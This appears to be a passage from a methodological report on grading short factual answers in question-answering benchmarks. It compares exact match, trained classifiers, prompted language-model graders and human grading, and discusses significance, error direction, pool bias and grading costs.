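Comparing the two margins of error is only a rough check, because it treats the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, when both systems answered the same ones. A paired test uses only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong, since the rest can't show which system is better. If the systems were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that got such a question right.

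On the 100 questions from EfficientQA, NAVER RDR and UCLNLP-FB were both right on 40 and both wrong on 27, so only one of them was right on the other 33. UCLNLP-FB was right on 50 in total, so it won 10 of those 33 and NAVER RDR won 23. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so this sample favours NAVER RDR.

The full contest results support the same conclusion. The exact-match scores are consistent with a test set of 1,800 questions, on which UCLNLP-FB led by 25 answers. If exactly one of the two systems was right on a third of the questions, as in the sample, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 24 answers in either direction, so the exact-match lead is little evidence that UCLNLP-FB was better. NAVER RDR led by about 50 answers under human grading, twice the typical chance difference, which is reasonable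 but not overwhelming evidence that it was the better system.

For InstructGPT and EMDR², the result depends on how many questions split them:

| Split questions | Won by InstructGPT | Won by EMDR² | Probability of a result this lopsided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 4% |
| 14 | 11 | 3 | 6% |
| 60 | 34 | 26 | 37% |

A lead of eight would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if one model was right and the other wrong on 12 questions or fewer. There were almost certainly many more such questions, because one model answers from memory and the other searches Wikipedia. So the experiment doesn't establish that InstructGPT was the best of the twelve models.

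Correcting for faulty references would help InstructGPT a little, because fewer of its answers match a reference. If 10% of matching answers were wrong, its lead would grow from 2.7 points to 4.6, which still wouldn't be decisive on 301 questions.

The reversal between InstructGPT and DPR, where exact match favored the wrong system, is much more secure. DPR leads by 12 points on exact match, about three standard errors, and InstructGPT leads by 17 points under human grading, more than four standard errors, even without pairing the two systems' answers by question.

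On SQuAD, human grading turned a clear lead into a tie. Bulian and colleagues gave an uncertainty for each score, which they estimated by repeatedly resampling the questions:

| Metric | Luke | XLNet | Luke's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 89.76 ± 0.30 | 88.60 ± 0.31 | 1.16 |
| Token F1 | 94.99 ± 0.18 | 94.15 ± 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Human | 96.76 ± 0.17 | 96.67 ± 0.18 | 0.09 |

Even if both systems had had the same q, about 0.7, human grading would have reduced the 1.16-point lead to about 0.35. XLNet's slightly higher q closed most of the remaining gap. Under human grading, the leaderboard's top two systems were not measurably different.

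### A 2002 system against language models

Kamalloo and colleagues also compared modern models with systems from two decades earlier. They used CuratedTREC 2002, a set of 444 questions from TREC's question-answering contests with patterns as reference answers.

The search-based models had to find their answers in the archive the contestants used in 2002, a collection of about a million news articles from the Associated Press, *The New York Times* and Xinhua. The researchers split it into more than four million passages of 100 words. The seven models included both settings of InstructGPT, which again answered from memory. Two people graded the answers and disagreed on 8.0% of them, compared with 13.6% on NQ-open, probably partly because there were no ambiguous questions.

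TREC's organisers supplied the original answers from 2002, and Kamalloo and colleagues scored the top four teams with the same patterns. The best system, LCCmain2002, got 88.1%, and the others got 62.4%, 54.0% and 47.3%. By pattern matching, LCCmain2002 also beat all seven modern models, leading the search-based ones by about 20 points.

Human grading left the search-based models in the same order but put InstructGPT ahead of LCCmain2002, by 1.9 points without examples and by 2.9 points with them. Two model graders that the researchers also tried, a trained classifier and a prompted InstructGPT, both left LCCmain2002 in front. (The leads imply human-graded scores of 90.0% and 91.0% for InstructGPT, although the paper elsewhere gives the higher one as 92%.)

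This comparison is unfair to the older system, because people graded InstructGPT's answers while LCCmain2002 kept its pattern-matching score. The patterns rejected 11.9% of LCCmain2002's answers. If people accepted a quarter of those, LCCmain2002 would match few-shot InstructGPT. They might accept fewer, because TREC's patterns probably fit the original contestants' answers better than those of later systems.

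The lead is also only about 13 answers out of 444. The experiment is good evidence that InstructGPT roughly matched the best system of 2002, but weak evidence that it was better.

### When the questions change too

In a conversation, a wrong answer can change what the person asks next. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Ditch the Gold Standard* using QuAC, a benchmark of recorded conversations in which one person asks about a passage they can't see and another answers from it. The usual test gives a model the recorded questions one at a time, each with the reference answers to the earlier questions, even if the model's own answers were wrong.

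The researchers instead had crowdworkers talk to four models about 100 passages, which produced 1,446 conversations and 15,059 question-answer pairs. Each worker asked 8 to 12 questions, then read the passage and marked the answers. The workers tended to mark "cannot answer" as wrong without checking the passage, and to accept any answer of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question. So two more people checked each conversation, and the majority verdict counted.

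| Test | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, with reference answers as the history | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| F1, with the model's own answers as the history | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Human-graded accuracy | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Human-graded accuracy, answerable questions only | 75.9 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 85.3 |

Human evaluation changed the ranking in two ways. BERT overtook GraphFlow, and ExCorD's 2.3-point lead over HAM almost vanished.

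However, the conversation history changed as well as the grading. BERT also overtakes GraphFlow on F1 when the history contains the models' own answers, so strict word matching can't be the main cause of that reversal. But some recorded questions stop making sense in that version of the test. In one conversation, the model fails to name a band's first song and the next recorded question is "How did it fare?" Li, Gao and colleagues found that 23% of ExCorD's questions became invalid in this way. A program that rewrote such questions left the four models in the same order.

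The models also got different questions. Of the questions people asked BERT, 34.6% couldn't be answered from the passage, compared with 20.6% for GraphFlow. GraphFlow answered more often, rightly or wrongly, which gave people more to follow up on. BERT correctly declined 95.2% of its unanswerable questions and GraphFlow only 72.5%, so BERT got more of the questions it was best at.

In QuAC, 20.2% of questions are unanswerable. If both models were tested on that mix with the same success rates, BERT would score 79.8% and GraphFlow 81.0%, so GraphFlow would win again. BERT wins only when more than about 24% of the questions are unanswerable, so GraphFlow is still the better choice for a designer who expects users to ask mostly answerable questions.

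ExCorD's F1 lead over HAM, however, grows from 2.3 to 4.0 points when the models see their own earlier answers, so the wrong history can't explain why people found the two equally good. More lenient grading might explain this, and so might the easier questions people ask in live conversations, such as "What else is interesting?"

Li, Gao and colleagues also compared the models passage by passage, and no automatic method agreed with people more than 70% of the time on which of two models did better. Rankings based on a handful of conversations are therefore much less reliable than those based on thousands of questions.

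### Rankings of recent systems

When current models score close together, the winner can still depend on the grader. In Sekharan and colleagues' 2026 experiment on SQuAD 2.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.45 points on exact match. After a model grader reviewed the mismatches, Claude led by 1.14 points. With 10,000 questions, each lead is about three standard errors, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain either one.

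Even simple metrics can rank models well when the models differ greatly in quality. Libovický and colleagues compared automatic and human rankings of open-weight models on their questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which, like tau, runs from -1 to 1.

| Metric | Correlation with human ranking, text questions | Correlation with human ranking, picture questions |
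|---|---|---|
| chrF (overlap of character sequences) | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word representations) | 0.82 | -0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as a grader | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Libovický and colleagues attribute the good results on text questions to the many names in the answers, since a correct name usually shares most of its letters with the reference. The ranking was also easy to get right because the best model was often 15 to 20 points ahead of the others. The comparison covers only a few models, so if two of them swap places in the ranking, a correlation can change noticeably.

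A metric can rank systems well even if it scores individual answers inaccurately. On individual answers to text questions, chrF's correlation with human verdicts was only 0.59, but many of its errors affect all the models alike and so barely change their ranking.

Replacing a model grader with people usually changes the ranking less than replacing exact match does. The four frontier models in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, for example, kept their order. But human grading can still decide a close competition. *SIGIR 2025* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025) describes the LiveRAG Challenge, in which 25 teams had two hours to answer 500 questions using the same language model and the same collection of web pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded every team, and people then graded the top 13 to decide the winners.

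The three best teams on the model grader's correctness score, which runs from -1 to 2, were Magikarp (1.232), UDInfo (1.201) and RMIT-ADMS (1.199). Human graders ranked RMIT-ADMS first. According to *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025), the team's system had the highest human scores on all three criteria: coverage of the reference answer, relevance to the question and general quality.

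The change of winner doesn't prove that the model grader was wrong. RMIT-ADMS competed in a different session from the other two, and the sessions shared only 105 questions, so the model grader's scores aren't strictly comparable across sessions. The human graders also considered fluency and length, while the correctness score covered only the content of the claims.

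## Can a language model replace the human grader?

A current language model can replace people in grading short factual answers if it has a correct reference answer and people have checked its verdicts on the same kind of answer. Without a reference, model graders accept many wrong answers. People need to check the verdicts because a grader that agrees with them on nearly all of one system's answers may disagree on almost a third of another's.

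### Trained classifiers

BEM, short for BERT matching, is a classifier that Bulian and colleagues built from BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. It takes a question, a reference answer and a system's answer, and scores how likely the two answers are to be equivalent. They trained it on 9,090 SQuAD examples that people had rated. To get realistic answers for these examples, they trained five question-answering models, each on a different four-fifths of SQuAD's training questions, and had each answer the remaining fifth.

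On new answers that did not exactly match a reference, BEM agreed with human raters 89.7% of the time. Token F1 agreed with them 76% of the time, or 83% with a tuned cut-off.

BEM needs the question because the question can determine whether a missing word matters, as with "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers". Adding the question raised BEM's accuracy in judging XLNet's answers from 89.3% to 90.7%. Adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5%, perhaps because the passage is long and only 2% to 3% of the examples require it.

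BEM's scores for whole systems were within 1.4 points of the human scores, but it did not reproduce the tie that human grading found between Luke and XLNet. It put Luke 1.03 points ahead, almost the same lead as exact match did. BEM scored Luke 0.27 points too high and XLNet 0.67 points too low, so small errors in opposite directions can determine which of two close systems ranks higher.

PEDANTS, the grader that Li and colleagues built on their seven quiz rules, is much smaller. It uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted features, in two steps:

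1. Predict what type of question it is (who, when, where and so on) and which quiz rule applies.
2. Combine those predictions with the words of the question and answers, token F1, precision and recall to decide whether the answer is correct.

The answer "Joseph Biden" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "Joe Biden", and so does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021". An F1 cut-off must therefore accept both answers or reject both, but PEDANTS can accept the first under its rule on aliases and reject the second under its rule on dates.

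PEDANTS takes up 5 MB and grades 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120 for the same number. But PEDANTS's vocabulary is limited to the words in its training data. If "cold" or "chilly" is missing, it can't detect that they mean nearly the same thing and falls back on counting shared words.

### Prompted language models

A prompted language model needs no training on graded answers. Kamalloo and colleagues used a very short prompt, which would look like this for the question about Warsaw:

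> Question: whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806? Answer: Napoleon's. Candidate: Napoleon. Is candidate correct?

"Answer" is the reference and "Candidate" is the system's answer. A large model can also use facts from its training. For example, it might accept "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing when the reference is "Peking".

Newer prompts are much longer. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions from late 2024, has a grading prompt of 963 words with many worked examples. The grader chooses one of three grades. The examples in this table come from the revised prompt in *SimpleQA Verified*, where the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children:

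| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer has the important information in the reference and contradicts none of it | Names Malia and Sasha and adds their dates of birth |
| Incorrect | The answer contradicts the reference, even if it sounds unsure | Names Malia, Sasha and Susan |
| Not attempted | The answer lacks important information but contradicts nothing | "I don't know" |

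A yes-or-no grader would give the last two answers the same score. The third grade lets a benchmark distinguish a model that often declines to answer from one that is often wrong.

### The first prompted graders

In 2023, model graders accepted most of the correct answers that exact match had rejected, but they made new errors on long answers. Kamalloo and colleagues tested three of these graders on the answers from their NQ-open experiment. Of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected, BEM still rejected 217 (56% fewer), InstructGPT 149 (70% fewer) and GPT-4 137 (72% fewer).

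BEM, InstructGPT and GPT-4 accepted most rewordings and most answers that differed from the reference only in precision. On list questions, InstructGPT and GPT-4 still rejected about half of the correct answers that exact match had missed, and BEM rejected about two-thirds. All three did little better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. This is to be expected of graders that compare answers with a reference, since the reference may not include every correct answer.

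The new errors came mainly from answers InstructGPT gave without examples in its prompt, which tended to be long. People marked 86 of these answers wrong, and 47 of those contained details that no source supported. For example, InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson, in convincing detail, as the winner of the 1975 Oscar for best actor, but he won the award in 1976. As a grader, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47 answers, while BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

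These errors changed the ranking. With InstructGPT as the grader, InstructGPT without examples scored 77.1% and came first of the twelve models, while the version with examples scored 67.8%. Human graders gave them 71.4% and 75.8%, respectively. BEM also put the version without examples ahead. Even so, both graders' rankings were much closer to the human ranking than exact match's was, with a Kendall's tau of 0.75 for InstructGPT and 0.70 for BEM, compared with 0.23 for exact match.

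The total of 77.1% also includes errors that partly cancel out. It is 17 answers too high out of 301, but InstructGPT accepted at least 30 wrong answers, so it must also have rejected at least 13 correct ones.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built a larger test of graders, the EVOUNA dataset, in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. They judged five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, then checked how often automatic graders agreed with them. Their prompted grader was GPT-3.5, the version that Kamalloo and colleagues called InstructGPT. For comparison, they used exact match on FiD's short answers and checked whether the chat-style systems' answers contained a reference answer.

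The table gives each grader's agreement with the human verdicts on Natural Questions, in percent. The last column comes from a second person who graded a sample of the answers.

| System that answered | GPT-3.5 as grader | Word matching | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 93.6 | 89.7 | 96.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 82.2 | 80.3 | 95.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 80.9 | 82.5 | 96.6 |
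| Bing Chat | 69.5 | 82.3 | 95.5 |

GPT-3.5 did well at grading FiD's answers, which are only a few words long. On three of the other four systems, checking whether the answer contained the reference answer worked better than GPT-3.5. It did worst on Bing Chat, whose answers included a lot of extra information. GPT-3.5 scored Bing Chat at 54.1% and ranked it last of the five. Human graders accepted 78% or 80% of Bing Chat's answers (the paper prints both figures) and ranked it first or second.

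GPT-3.5 was far too strict here, although it had been too lenient with InstructGPT's long answers in Kamalloo and colleagues' experiment. Researchers therefore can't measure a grader's leniency once and subtract it from every later score.

Changing the prompt had mixed effects on GPT-3.5's grading. When Wang and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, its agreement with human graders rose from 69.5% to 80.4% on Bing Chat's answers but fell from 93.6% to 90.2% on FiD's. Asking it to give reasons for each judgment lowered agreement on Bing Chat's answers to 55.6%.

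No person would make some of the mistakes. When asked for the first chief minister of West Bengal, the system answered Bidhan Chandra Roy. The reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh, but GPT-3.5 marked the system's answer correct. It may have used what it learned in training instead of the reference.

### Agreement since 2025

More recent graders agree with people more often, and the wording of the prompt matters less. Ho and colleagues tested three open-weight models as graders. The average correlation with human labels was 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Qwen's correlation stayed between 0.85 and 0.91 with four other prompts. The simplest prompts tended to work best, and Qwen reached 0.91 without the passage in the prompt.

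The average hides large differences between types of answer:

| Type of answer | Answers graded | Qwen's correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 336 | 0.90 |
| Name | 464 | 0.86 |
| Place | 240 | 0.77 |
| Job | 72 | 0.35 |

Answers about jobs are hard to grade because people often have several, and the grader has to decide whether a list that includes the right one counts. One question asked which profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, and the reference was "actor". A system answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". Qwen accepted this and the human grader did not. The figure for jobs is imprecise because it comes from only nine questions with eight answers each.

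The choice of grader can also change a score greatly. On Quoref, a reading benchmark about what names and pronouns refer to, an older Mistral 7B scored 57.9 with Qwen as the grader, 65.6 with the newer Mistral 7B and 80.5 with Llama. The three graders' scores for a much stronger system, Llama 3.1 70B, were only 4 points apart. A weak system gives more wrong answers, so a lenient grader has more chances to accept one.

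Ho and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own answers when grading. They counted cases in which a model accepted its own non-matching answer and six other graders all rejected it. This happened for 5.8% of the non-matching answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but for less than 1% of those from the three other models they tested. A grader with a reference answer has little opportunity to favour itself, because it only has to compare two short answers.

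However, the correlations exclude questions with wrong reference answers. Ho and colleagues drew 200 questions for human grading and dropped 39 for this reason, but a model grader would encounter such questions in ordinary use. Only one person labelled each remaining answer, so the study can't show whether the model disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They distinguish answer matching, in which a model checks an answer against a reference, from judging, in which it grades without one. They measured agreement using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does.

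They first used difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions for which a program can reliably check the answers:

| Method | Scott's pi with the program's verdicts |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 with a reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B with a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Giving the test as multiple choice | 0.26 |

The reference mattered far more than the size of the model. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the small Qwen model, but without a reference it has to work out whether the solution is right. With a reference, a model only has to check whether two expressions are equal. A reference doesn't make grading easier for every task. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, checking the answer for a loop is easier than deciding whether it has the same structure as a reference network.

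The researchers then used questions answered in words, from the science and general-knowledge benchmarks MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They removed the multiple-choice options and had people grade the free-form answers of four frontier models. Small Qwen3 graders with a reference answer agreed with people almost as well as two people agreed with each other, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models reached that level. Frontier models without a reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct.

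Chandak and colleagues cite a similar result from Krumdick and colleagues (2025), who found that in business and finance, small models with a reference answer graded better than larger models without one. Benchmark makers may therefore gain more from writing and checking good reference answers than from paying for a larger grader.

Because the questions required specialist knowledge, the human graders, like the models, compared each answer with the reference. The experiment shows that models can make that comparison about as well as people, but not that they can find a mistake in the reference. Chandak and colleagues also kept only questions that both human graders considered specific enough and thought had a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions, so the remaining set mostly lacked the list questions and ambiguous questions that earlier graders had failed on.

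### Repairing the SimpleQA grader

Many remaining errors come from gaps in the instructions. To find such gaps for *SimpleQA Verified*, researchers at Google had a model grade each answer ten times with the original SimpleQA prompt, using a setting that made the verdicts vary. They then read the answers whose grades varied most and made several changes to the prompt.

Numbers caused grading problems because the prompt required answers to be correct to the last significant figure. When asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, a model answered 8,333, which the old grader marked wrong because the reference was 8,282. The new reference includes an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365, so the answer now passes. Small counts must still be exact, but the margin is about 1% for most medium-sized numbers and about 5% for large ones.

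Adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4. Some of the ranges are debatable. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578. An answer of 2.2 million would pass, although it would be wrong under the quiz rules behind PEDANTS.

The new prompt also instructs the grader to consider only the part of a response that directly answers the question. For example, when asked who was governor of Assam between two dates in 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa and added that he stayed in office until 1950. Such additions had caused the old grader to make errors. Under the new rule, they don't matter unless they contradict the reference. A model can therefore add an invented detail without losing credit, because the score measures only the accuracy of the direct answer.

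Finally, an answer that offers several possibilities without settling on one counts as "not attempted", so a model can't earn credit by listing guesses. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether vague or multiple answers could fool their graders, and they warn that stronger graders may be needed once developers start optimising for the score.

### From false rejections to false acceptances

A grader's agreement with people doesn't reveal whether its scores are too high or too low. Let a be the share of all answers that are false acceptances and r the share that are false rejections. Then

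disagreement with people = a + r

error in the score = a − r

The score is exactly right if the grader wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, however many it misgrades in total. But if nearly all its errors go one way, the score is off by almost the full share of misgraded answers, even when that share is small.

That happened in *VisualNeedle*, the benchmark of crowded images. Three people reviewed 1,800 automatic verdicts, which came from exact match followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro:

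| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic procedure accepted | 790 | 61 |
| Automatic procedure rejected | 3 | 946 |

Automatic and human grades agreed on 96.4% of answers, with a kappa of 0.93, which is better than most pairs of people achieve on short answers. But people overturned 61 of the 851 acceptances (7.2%) and 3 of the 949 rejections (0.3%). In the notation above, a is 3.4% and r is 0.2%, so the automatic score of 47.3% was 3.2 points too high. Gemini's error rate on the answers it accepted is probably higher than 7.2%, because some of the 851 acceptances were exact matches, which are rarely wrong.

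The grader handled translation well, accepting the Chinese title of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* when the reference was in English. It wrongly accepted "A Hello Kitty doll" for an object that the reference called "Cat". The two are related, but a branded toy is a different answer from an animal. There was no clear sign that Gemini favoured its own answers, since its verdicts on its own two runs matched human verdicts at least as often as its verdicts on other models did.

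In *ListQA*, automatic grading errs in the opposite direction, as GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher when people graded its lists. To grade a list automatically, a program splits it into items and pairs them with reference items so that the total word overlap is as high as possible. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judges each pair, and any unpaired item counts as wrong. *ListQA* uses this procedure because a grader that sees the whole list tends to accept it if most of the items look plausible.

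Pairing also saves work, since comparing each of ten items with each of ten references would take 100 judgments instead of ten. But it may make the grader stricter. If a correct item shares few words with its reference, the program can pair it with the wrong reference, and the language model will then correctly mark the two as not matching.

The direction of the error has varied with the grader and the answers:

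| Answers | Grader | Automatic score | Human score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT without examples | Exact match | 12.6 | 71.4 | −58.8 |
| InstructGPT without examples | BEM | 63.5 | 71.4 | −7.9 |
| InstructGPT without examples | InstructGPT | 77.1 | 71.4 | +5.7 |
| Bing Chat on Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 54.1 | 78 or 80 | −24 or −26 |
| Six runs on *VisualNeedle* | Exact match, then Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.3 | 44.1 | +3.2 |
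| GPT-5.4 on *ListQA* | GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Recent graders make much smaller errors than exact match, and their errors are more often false acceptances. As graders get better at recognising rewordings, they make fewer false rejections, so false acceptances make up more of the total. The frontier models in *Blind Men and the Elephant* also scored slightly lower under human grading.

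A model grader that follows its instructions and marks against the reference will still reject correct answers when the reference is wrong. Using AusClinBench's outdated key on rheumatic fever, such a grader would have failed all 19 models that gave the current rule. A grader that relied on its own knowledge instead might have passed them, but that may also be why GPT-3.5 accepted the wrong chief minister.

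### Why one agreement figure does not carry over

A grader's agreement with people depends partly on how many of the answers are right. Suppose that a grader accepts a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and that h is the human-graded accuracy. Then

automatic score = s·h + f·(1 − h)

In the *VisualNeedle* audit, the procedure accepted 790 of the 793 answers that people considered correct, so s is 99.6%. It also accepted 61 of the 1,007 that people considered wrong, so f is 6.1%. The table keeps s and f fixed and changes only the answering system's accuracy. The middle row shows the actual audit results.

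| Human-graded accuracy | Automatic score | Error in points | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.4% | +5.4 | 94.5% | 0.75 |
| 44% | 47.3% | +3.2 | 96.4% | 0.93 |
| 90% | 90.3% | +0.3 | 99.1% | 0.95 |

The same grader is nearly perfect for a strong system but inflates a weak one's score by half. The effect was smaller in the audit, where the least accurate model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, dropped the most under human grading, from 33.3% to 28.7%. Graders need more careful checks on difficult benchmarks, because most of the answers are wrong and the grader might accept any of them by mistake.

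If s and f are the same for every system, the automatic score still ranks the systems correctly, because it always rises with h. The ranking can be wrong when s or f differs between systems, as happened when GPT-3.5 graded FiD and Bing Chat. A grader validated on short answers may have a different s and f on long ones.

Training a model to grade doesn't remove this problem. Li and colleagues found that Prometheus 2, an open model fine-tuned to evaluate long responses, often failed on short ones. For example, it rejected "four" when the reference was "four albums", even though the question asked how many albums a band had recorded.

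Agreement also depends on the standard the human graders applied. Li and colleagues say GPT-4 made an error when it accepted "2018" for "March 25, 2018". Kamalloo and colleagues' graders could accept a year in place of a full date, so GPT-4 may have been right by their standard.

Published figures also often cover different sets of answers. BEM's 89.5% accuracy on Luke's answers covers only those that failed exact match, about 10% of the total. If the exact matches are all correct, BEM graded roughly 99% of Luke's answers correctly. The 96.4% for *VisualNeedle* includes exact matches, so it is not comparable with BEM's 89.5%.

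### When a model can replace people

A language model can replace the human grader for questions with one short, settled answer, provided that the reference answer is correct and the grader is a recent model that sees it. Chandak and colleagues found that, under those conditions, models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The grader doesn't have to be large, and if it is a small open-weight model, its developer can't change or withdraw it between two evaluations.

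Researchers still need people to grade a sample of the answers they plan to score, including some from each kind of system they want to compare. A sample of FiD's answers would have suggested that GPT-3.5 was a good grader, and only a sample of Bing Chat's would have revealed the problem. The sample should include answers the automatic grader accepted. Checking only the rejections made sense for exact match, but in the *VisualNeedle* audit it would have found only 3 of the 64 errors. Researchers can also use the sample to correct the automatic score statistically.

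The grader's errors also have to be small compared with the differences researchers want to measure. An error of 3 points doesn't matter much if one system leads another by 20. If the lead is 2 points, people should grade both systems' answers, or at least the answers to questions where the grader gave the two systems different verdicts.

Model graders are a poor replacement for humans when the list of correct answers is open-ended, the question is ambiguous or nobody has checked the reference answers. They also do poorly when grading requires research. For example, contestants on *Jeopardy!* had to name the capital about which the anarchist Peter Kropotkin had written an encyclopedia entry. The expected response was Moscow, but the show's experts eventually accepted a contestant's response of Saint Petersburg because it was Russia's capital for most of Kropotkin's life. Li and colleagues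 examined 45 such responses on which every automatic method they tried, including GPT-4, disagreed with the experts.

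## What does human grading cost, and how can a few grades go further?

Grading a full benchmark by hand can cost thousands of dollars, and each new system adds to the cost because it produces some answers that nobody has graded. Researchers can reduce the work by grading a random sample by hand and using those grades to correct an automatic score. With a good automatic grader, about 150 human grades can be as informative as 1,000 human grades used alone.

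### Counting the judgments

At TREC-8 in 1999, assessors read about 192 strings for each of 200 questions. Three people judged every string, making roughly 115,000 judgments in total.

Later experiments are smaller, partly because researchers merge identical answers before grading. Kamalloo and colleagues graded twelve models, which gave 3,612 answers to 301 questions, but only 1,490 of these answers were distinct. Two people graded each distinct answer and a third settled the 202 disagreements, making 3,182 judgments. At the same rate, the full NQ-open test set of 3,610 questions would require about 38,000 judgments.

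Merging identical answers cut the number to grade by 59% on NQ-open but only 40% on CuratedTREC, where seven models gave 3,108 answers, of which 1,872 were distinct. With fewer models, there are fewer chances for two of them to give the same answer. InstructGPT also produced two of the seven sets of answers on CuratedTREC, compared with two of twelve on NQ-open, and its long sentences are unlikely to match another model's answer word for word.

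### What a grade costs

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018), crowdsourced grading cost $0.40 per answer. Workers graded answers to questions from MS MARCO, a benchmark in which systems read up to ten paragraphs and answer in their own words. Each worker first decided whether the answer was plausible, then checked it against the paragraphs and highlighted the text that supported the decision. Highlighting made the grades much better without raising the price.

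Two or three workers graded each answer, and it is unclear whether the $0.40 paid for one worker's grade or for all the grades on an answer. The table gives the cost of Kamalloo and colleagues' procedure under both readings.

| Questions graded | Distinct answers | Judgments | Cost at $0.40 per answer | Cost at $0.40 per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 301 from NQ-open | 1,490 | 3,182 | $596 | $1,273 |
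| All 3,610 | about 17,900 | about 38,000 | about $7,100 | about $15,300 |

These are 2018 prices for crowd workers. Chaganty and colleagues also paid workers $0.75 for a tutorial that took five or six minutes, which is about $8 an hour. At that rate, $0.40 buys about three minutes of work. If a specialist charged $50 an hour and also took three minutes per answer, the full test set would cost about $45,000. GPT-4 cost about 1.2 cents per answer when Li and colleagues used it as a grader.

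### Why old grades don't cover new systems

Answer patterns are one way to apply old grades to new wordings. For TREC-8, 338 patterns covered all the questions, and the system ranking they produced had a Kendall's tau of 0.96 with the assessors' ranking. But the test favoured the patterns, because they came from the answers of the same systems being ranked.

Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, examined how systems that did not take part in TREC are scored. By 2002, a TREC response paired an answer with a document, and assessors accepted it only if the document showed that the answer was right. After each contest, NIST released answer patterns and a list of documents known to support an answer. Other researchers used these to score new systems, a use the organisers had never intended.

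The patterns alone accepted too many responses. One question asked who the first black heavyweight champion was. A system could correctly answer "Jack Johnson" but cite an article that mentions Johnson without saying he was the first. The pattern would accept this response, but an assessor would mark it unsupported.

Also requiring a listed document made the scoring too strict. The lists averaged fewer than four documents per question, and a system that found the answer anywhere else got no credit. When a person answered 100 of the questions from 2002 by hand, finding a correct answer in the collection each time, the automatic procedure scored this "perfect" run at only 0.53.

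Lin then simulated a newcomer by deleting from the lists every document that only one team had contributed, and rescoring that team. The best run of 2003 fell from 0.649 to 0.446, and from first place to seventh. This effect is called pool bias. Systems whose answers went into the judged pool get full credit for what they found, while a later system gets credit only where it agrees with them. Good systems lose the most because they have more correct answers that can go uncredited.

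Comparing two newcomers with each other is also unreliable. With the complete lists, the automatic scores for 2003 reversed the official order of 154 pairs of runs. With both runs' contributions deleted from the lists, they reversed 245. In 49 of those 245 pairs, the official scores differed by more than 0.05, the difference Lin considered large enough to trust.

These losses came from missing documents, so they don't apply directly to benchmarks that check only the answer, but a list of accepted answers has the same weakness. Kamalloo and colleagues' expanded reference lists were fair to their twelve models because people had graded all twelve. A thirteenth model would get credit only for wordings that one of the others had already used. If it wrote in sentences, as InstructGPT did without examples, it could lose most of the 59 points that human grading added to InstructGPT's score. A model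 that copied phrases, as DPR does, would lose much less.

Document search largely avoids pool bias because assessors typically read the top 100 documents from every system, which usually include most of what a new system will find. A question-answering system at TREC contributed only one response per question. Lin suggested having assessors search for supporting documents themselves, starting from the known answer. For example, only 28 articles in the collection mention both Pompeii and Vesuvius, so a person could read them all. That would produce a better list of documents, but assessors still couldn't predict how a future system will word its answers.

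### Grading a random sample

Researchers who need only a system's overall score don't have to grade every answer. If people accept a share h of n randomly chosen answers, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

For a system that is right half the time, 100 grades give a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many grades, so 400 grades give about 5 points. A margin of 3 points takes 1,067 grades, and 1 point takes about 9,600.

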